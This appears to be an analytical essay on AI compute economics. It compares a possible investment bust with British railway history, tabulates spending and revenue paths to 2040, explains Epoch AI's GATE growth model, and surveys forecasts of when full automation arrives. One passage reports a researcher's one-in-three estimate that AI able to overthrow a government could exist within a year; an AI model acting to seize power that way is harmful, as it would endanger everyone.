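A government could replace impatient investors. OpenAI's finance chief raised the possibility of federal support in November 2025 (Brookings, *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*, 2025). The US government helped pay for railroads in the 19th century, though Britain's railways relied almost entirely on private money. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its military, so it could afford a $140 billion training system if it saw a strong security reason to build one. Taking over the whole industry's spending would be like paying for a second military, and a state that did so would have little reason to let the cost grow 70% a year.

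These motives make a complete halt unlikely. They would probably keep a few leading companies investing through a bad period, but much less money would be available to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

### What a bust would do to compute

After a bust, the installed chips would keep running, whoever ended up owning them, because they cost little to power. Most would also be fairly new. If compute purchases grew 2.5 times a year until the end of 2028, chips more than three years old would make up only 6% of the stock.

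The table compares three spending paths from that point. Spending stays flat in one, follows the pattern of British railway investment after 1847 in another, and immediately falls by 80% in the third. In all three, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, and owners keep all their old chips.

| Growth in the world's stock of compute | Flat spending | Railway path | Sudden 80% fall |
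|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1.84× | 1.63× | 1.17× |
| 2030 | 1.64× | 1.41× | 1.20× |
| 2031 | 1.55× | 1.21× | 1.23× |
| 2032 | 1.49× | 1.19× | 1.27× |
| 2033 | 1.46× | 1.22× | 1.29× |
| **Five years together** | **10×** | **4.0×** | **2.8×** |

On the railway path, the stock of compute would grow fourfold by the end of 2033, compared with almost a hundredfold if growth continued at 2.5 times a year. A railway-style bust would therefore leave the world with about 4% of the compute it would otherwise have had. If chipmakers gave up their profits and each dollar bought twice as much compute after 2028, the stock would grow sevenfold on the railway path instead of fourfold.

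AI spending could fall faster than railway spending did. A half-built railway earned nothing, so its owners had to keep paying until it was finished. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost and arrive near the end of construction, so a company can finish the building and leave part of it empty. Purchase commitments like Alphabet's would slow the fall, but suppliers often renegotiate when a customer cannot pay.

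Surviving developers might have more compute than these totals suggest. If a company held 10% of the world's chips and rented enough cheap capacity from failed rivals to reach 30%, its compute would triple, on top of any growth in the world's stock. Chips in a working data center can serve a new customer almost immediately, whereas unused fiber couldn't be used until local connections were built. The company could make this gain only once, and training its largest models might still require new chips linked together at one site.

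Spending on compute would also fall if a bust damaged the wider economy, because the cloud giants pay for many of their chips with profits from advertising and retail. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that the end of the boom would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, well short of a recession. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by an average of more than one point after earlier investment booms, and slowed most after the dot-com boom. *After the AI Crash* (2026), published by Vanderbilt University, warns that hidden debts could make a collapse resemble 2008. Furman's model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, so it probably understates the damage if many borrowers default at once.

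Investors can take many years to regain their patience after a bust. The British Parliament authorized 4,538 miles of railway in 1846 but only 8 miles in 1850, and Britain's next railway boom came in the 1860s. If AI investors took as long to recover from a bust in 2029, spending would stay low for most of the 2030s. They might recover sooner, because chips need replacing within a few years and customers who still wanted AI would have to pay for new ones.

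## What continued scaling would cost in the 2030s

If the AI boom does not end in a bust, the cost of further scaling depends mostly on how fast spending grows from its 2027 level. Fitzgerald expects the four cloud giants alone to spend $1 trillion that year, which is on the low side. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five largest US cloud companies, and the Wall Street consensus is $1.1 trillion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce's wider count exceeds $1.5 trillion and that part of the increase will go on more expensive components, so that part won't buy more compute.

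The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027, with price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 each year. All amounts are in 2027 prices. The percentages are shares of world output, assuming output is $115 trillion in 2027 and grows 3% a year, the recent average according to Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in compute bought | Years to a 2,000-fold increase | Spending in 2035 | Spending in 2040 |
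|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4× | 23 | $1 trillion (0.7%) | $1 trillion (0.6%) |
| 1.2× | 1.68× | 15 | $4.3 trillion (3%) | $10.7 trillion (6%) |
| 1.5× | 2.1× | 10 | $26 trillion (18%) | $195 trillion (115%) |
| 2× | 2.8× | 7 | $256 trillion (176%) | 49 times world output |

Even the fastest of these paths takes longer than the six years, from 2022 to 2028, in which Nesov expected training systems to grow 2,000-fold. To match the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales, spending would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, passing a tenth of world output in 2032.

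If AI spending grew by 50% a year, it would absorb about 70% of the world's savings by 2035, assuming people kept saving a quarter of output. Growth of 20% a year is the fastest in the table that an ordinary economy could sustain to 2040. Even at that rate, spending would reach 6% of world output in 2040, close to the 7.3% of British output that went into railways in 1847. British railway spending stayed that high for only one year, while AI spending would still be rising in 2040.

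Starting from $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion raises every amount by half, but spending would reach each level only about two years sooner at 20% growth and one year sooner at 50%.

In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasting with Erdil at Epoch AI, gave a rough guide to how slower growth would affect AI's abilities. Besiroglu counted about one major new capability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, for every thousandfold increase in training compute, which had meant about one every three years in the preceding decade. He thought there might be room for another 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase before compute took a sizable share of world output.

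If training compute grew at the rates in the table, a thousandfold increase would take 21 years with flat spending, 13 years with 20% growth and 9 years with 50% growth. The count of capabilities is imprecise because it depends on which ones are considered major, and better algorithms contributed to all of them. But if the count is roughly right, progress that took a few years would take two decades with flat spending.

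### The revenue each path needs

The next table again assumes a five-year life, a 10% return and 67 cents of each revenue dollar going to compute. Faster growth lowers the revenue needed per dollar of capex because more of the repayment comes later.

| Yearly growth in spending | Revenue needed per dollar of capex | Revenue needed in 2035 | Revenue needed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.10 | $2.1 trillion (1.4%) | $2.1 trillion (1.2%) |
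| 1.2× | $1.25 | $5.4 trillion (4%) | $13 trillion (8%) |
| 1.5× | $0.74 | $19 trillion (13%) | $144 trillion (85%) |
| 2× | $0.40 | $102 trillion (70%) | 19 times world output |

Flat spending would cost less than the other paths, but it would still not be easy to finance. The industry would need the full $2.1 trillion in annual revenue by 2032, once five years of $1 trillion budgets had built up. Customers were paying $175 billion a year in June 2026, so revenue would have to grow by half every year until 2032. That is much slower than revenue has grown recently, but fast for an industry that has stopped increasing its investment.

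If spending grows 20% a year, AI companies would need $5.4 trillion in 2035, about what they would earn by doing half of the world's remote work at half the wage cost. By 2040, they would need two-thirds of what employers now pay for all remote work. If spending grows 50% a year, they would need nearly all of what employers now pay for remote work by 2035. Two to three years later, they would need $50 trillion, roughly what all the world's workers earn, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

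Erdil's preferred revenue projection, in which growth slows by 30% with each doubling, falls a little short of the 20% path. Starting from OpenAI's and Anthropic's October revenue and a nine-month doubling time, it gives about $4.2 trillion in 2035 and $9 trillion in 2040. That would support spending growth of about 15% a year, and compute purchases would then grow by a factor of 1.6 a year. So even if revenue growth slows considerably, compute could grow faster than price-performance alone allows, though much more slowly than today's factor of 2.5 a year.

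Goldman Sachs strategists are more optimistic, estimating that the five cloud companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. But the capital charge on $1.2 trillion is already $317 billion, before power, staff or any payment for equipment bought in earlier years. The estimate may be reasonable for companies that also use the chips in their advertising and retail businesses, but it is too low for an industry that has to cover its costs by selling AI.

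### How automation could pay for more compute

All of these shares depend on the assumption that AI doesn't change how fast the world economy grows. In the optimistic case for the 2030s, AI speeds up growth. It does work that people used to do, the economy produces more, and companies use part of the extra output to buy compute. The new compute automates more work, and the cycle repeats.

A simple calculation shows how strong this feedback would have to be. Let *e* be the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. Let *g* be the economy's growth rate without AI and *p* the rate at which price-performance improves, both as continuously compounded rates. If AI spending stays at a fixed share of output, compute grows at *p* plus the growth rate of output, G. Then

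G = g + e × (p + G), which gives G = (g + e × p) ÷ (1 − e).

| Rise in output when compute doubles | e | Yearly growth in output | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.04 | 4.7% | 1.47× |
| 10% | 0.14 | 9.2% | 1.53× |
| 30% | 0.38 | 29% | 1.8× |
| 50% | 0.58 | 73% | 2.4× |

Weak feedback from compute to economic output would make the world richer but speed up compute growth only slightly. If each doubling of compute raised output by 10%, the economy would grow three times as fast as it does now, but compute would grow by a factor of only 1.53 a year instead of 1.44. To keep compute growing at nearly its present rate without spending a larger share of output on it, the economy would have to grow about 70% a year. As *e* approaches 1, the growth rate rises without limit.

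The share of output spent on AI can also rise, but only up to a limit. Going from 1% to 10% would increase compute tenfold once, and after that spending could grow only as fast as the economy. In an economy growing 3% a year, spending would pass 10% of output in 2043 if it grew 20% a year, and in 2034 if it grew 50%. For spending to keep growing 50% a year, automation would have to be raising world growth dramatically by about 2034.

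AI's effect on world output is still small. Customers' spending on generative AI in June 2026 was about 0.15% of world output. Some customers surely gain more than they pay, but unless they gain many times more, each recent doubling of compute has added well under 1% to output.

### The GATE model, step by step

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) represents this feedback in much more detail. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which investment leads to more compute, compute leads to more automated work, and automated work leads to more investment.

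The chain starts with spending on chips. The stock of compute grows with new purchases and loses about 30% a year through failures and obsolescence:

yearly change in stock = investment × hardware efficiency − 0.3 × existing stock

Expanding quickly costs extra because chip factories and their suppliers take time to grow. In the model, these extra costs rise more than proportionally with the pace of expansion. Research improves both hardware and software. Better hardware helps only the chips bought from then on, while better software makes every existing chip more useful. Effective compute is the stock of computing hardware multiplied by software efficiency.

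Some of the effective compute goes to training, and the amount used in the largest training run determines the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. If the threshold is 10³⁰ operations and full automation takes 10³⁵, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of tasks. Within limits, running a model for longer can substitute for a larger training run, but making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much compute when the model runs.

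The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers doing a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The model calculates output from digital workers, human workers, buildings, machines and natural resources.

Tasks in GATE are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the value of the others, just as a factory with unlimited designers still needs people to assemble the product. The default strength of this effect implies a simple limit. If AI can do a share *s* of tasks and digital workers are unlimited, and people move freely to the remaining tasks, the economy's effective labor can rise by at most a factor of

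(1 − s)^−2.54.

The limit is 2.5 at 30% automation, 10 at 60% and almost 350 at 90%. If people could not change tasks, the limits would be 1.7, 4 and 35. In the example with five tenfold steps, doubling effective compute at 30% automation would raise the first of these limits by about 25%. With enough new buildings and machines, output could rise almost as much, so the feedback would be close to the 30% row in the previous table.

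In the final step, an imaginary planner who knows the future divides output between consumption and investment to give households the most valuable consumption over time. Because compute bought today speeds up automation, the planner invests heavily long before AI produces much.

### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment in AI for 2025 under the model was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because spending $25 trillion to get full automation a year sooner looks worthwhile if automation is worth something like the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. The default simulation also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which they themselves call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

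Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results more realistic. Letting the planner see only a tenth of the benefit from research, as a company might if rivals copied its discoveries, hardly affected investment in 2025. They also had the planner believe there was an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Together the two changes cut investment to about 15% of output, still far above anything investors have provided. When they also stopped displaced workers from changing tasks, the economy still grew 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

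Potlogea and Ho could not say exactly why actual investment was so much lower. They suggested that investors might fear regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap enough for physical work, or know something important that the model leaves out. They still concluded that the world was probably investing too little in AI, at least before counting the harm AI might do.

Other researchers at Epoch AI doubted GATE's $25 trillion result because real investors expand in steps and check the returns as they go. GATE also leaves out most of the lead time between steps, so its simulated investor can keep spending through years when a real lender would ask for evidence of returns.

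A more basic limitation for financial questions is that GATE has no prices, wages, interest rates or competing companies. Its planner counts everything households gain from cheaper work, but investors' returns depend on what AI companies can charge. If competition passed most of the savings to customers, an investment could greatly benefit the world while causing heavy losses for its investors. GATE can therefore show that the economy would be rich enough to pay for the compute, but not that investors would earn a return on it.

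The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but questioned its fixed relationship between human and AI work. AI that at first helps experienced staff might later replace or supervise them, which could change the forecasts considerably. Golub added that companies may invest more than a planner would want if they hope to win a monopoly. Competition among the large cloud companies may already be having this effect, so actual investment will not necessarily stay below GATE's recommended level.

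AI investment has moved some way towards the level in the GATE model. In March 2025, Epoch AI described investment of 10% of world output as about 50 times the level at the time. By late 2026, spending was almost 1% of world output, so 10% was little more than ten times as much. This increase is weak support for GATE, because a bubble would also have raised spending.

### Erdil's later start for the feedback

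Erdil accepts that automation can eventually produce explosive growth but expects the feedback to start late. The economy has to automate a wide range of work before its total output rises enough to supply far more chips, power and data. Erdil thinks automating a few valuable jobs, even AI research, would not be enough.

In a 2025 conversation, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then also at Epoch AI, both expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work. Barnett argued that AI would contribute mainly by doing the many routine jobs that keep an economy running, since biological researchers, for example, earn a tiny share of total pay. Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to stay above 5% for a couple of years, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. If Erdil was right, AI companies would have to finance scaling throughout the 2030s from an economy growing at roughly its usual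 rate.

Erdil also doubted that AI would do this work cheaply at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. This pattern fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people do effortlessly are very hard for machines, probably because evolution has had so long to refine the abilities involved. On this view, the last tasks to be automated will need the most compute, and AI will at first be no more efficient at them than a human brain.

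Erdil therefore asked when the world's AI chips would match the computing power of its brains. At the price expected some 20 years after 2025, a dollar would buy 3×10²⁰ operations, and $10 trillion a year would buy

3×10²⁰ × 10¹³ ÷ (3.15×10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second.

A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, so all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. The $10 trillion would therefore buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the same prices, $1 trillion a year, the flat path in the first table, would match them.

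Based on figures for 2026, this could happen sooner. An H100 also performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so matching eight billion brains takes about eight billion H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and, at recent growth rates, will have sold roughly 125 million by the end of 2027. If owners kept every chip running, the total would reach eight billion around 2038 with flat spending, 2035 with 20% growth and 2033 with 50% growth. These dates are earlier than Erdil's numbers imply because Erdil assumed more expensive compute.

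If Erdil's comparison is a good guide, the choice between flat spending and 50% growth changes the date by only about five years. That difference is small next to the uncertainty in the comparison itself. If a brain's work took ten times as much computing power, the date would be seven years later with flat spending and three years later with 50% growth. Matching the brain's raw speed also doesn't mean that anyone knows how to train a system to do a person's job. Erdil offered the comparison as a reasonable default, and it works best as a check on whether a spending path is far too small. None of the four paths is far too small by this check.

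### The positions in November 2026

Erdil's forecasts have moved steadily earlier. In 2023, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 40 years. In early 2025 the estimate was about 30 years, and by April 2025 the expected date was around 2045. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation during *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted on November 27, 2026.

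Revenue explains part of the change. In 2023, Erdil thought that leading AI companies might be earning $30–100 billion a year within ten years. Less than three years after that forecast, Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $81 billion. Erdil told Barnett that underestimating revenue growth had been the most informative error, more so than underestimating progress in mathematics. Besiroglu said in 2025 that $100 billion of revenue at OpenAI would not change the outlook much, but that $500 billion would. OpenAI's revenue is still well below both figures.

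In April 2025 Erdil thought AI was very far from playing an unfamiliar video game from Steam, a large online game store, but in the November debate Erdil expected AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027 and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Robots matter for financing because physical work accounts for more than half of wages, and revenue from remote work alone could not support 50% growth in spending beyond about 2035.

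Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in the debate for a much earlier date. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, after which progress would probably accelerate sharply and weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do would soon disappear. He put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%.

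Others gave similarly early dates that month. Patel expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030 and defends this view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In *Paul Christiano* (2026), safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if developers don't slow down.

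These early dates depend on a software-only singularity, which would need little new hardware. If one happens that soon, developers need financing only until about 2028, and lenders and shareholders have already committed much of that money. The spending paths for the 2030s would then no longer apply. Erdil puts the probability of a software-only singularity in the next three years at only 10–20%, because researchers also need real-world data and compute for experiments.

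If software cannot do it alone, the optimistic case requires revenue from partial automation to last until broad automation begins to raise output. Spending growth of 15–20% a year fits fairly well with Erdil's 2040 median. It requires $9–13 trillion of revenue in 2040, which AI that was about to automate all work could plausibly earn. Growth of 50% a year requires broad automation by about 2034. Forecasters who expect a sharp slowdown around 2030 must believe that revenue will level off at no more than a few trillion dollars. That could happen if AI stops short of doing whole jobs, or if competition leaves most of the value with customers.

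### How better algorithms would reduce the bill

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute, so they can replace some of the spending. *GATE* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result has halved every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute therefore grows by the product of three factors:

growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

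Suppose AI companies want the effective compute they buy to grow fourfold each year, slightly slower than it does now. The table shows what they would have to spend in 2035, again assuming they spend $1 trillion in 2027.

| Compute needed for the same result halves every | Spending growth required | Spending in 2035 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.70× | $69 trillion | 48% |
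| 12 months | 1.43× | $17 trillion | 12% |
| 9 months | 1.13× | $2.7 trillion | 2% |
| 8 months | 1.01× | $1.1 trillion | 0.7% |

Across just the published estimates of algorithmic progress, the implied cost ranges from an amount the industry could probably pay to half of world economic output. A forecast that covers only growth in spending and chips therefore omits the factor that could change the answer most. If algorithms improved slightly faster than the fastest of these estimates, AI could keep advancing at nearly its present rate with no growth in spending.

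However, the estimates come from years when developers' compute for experiments grew several-fold annually, and progress may slow when that growth does. If spending stayed flat but the compute needed kept halving every year, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year and increase 2,000-fold in about seven years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the same increase would take about 15 years. Erdil adds that many important improvements work only at large scale. If so, a developer that stopped building larger systems would lose some of the algorithmic gains it was relying on instead.

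AI companies might also respond to better algorithms by spending more. If a chip can do twice as much useful work, buying another one becomes more attractive, provided that customers want the extra work and competition does not halve the price of that work. Faster algorithmic progress would then lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but total spending would keep rising because companies would aim for a higher level.
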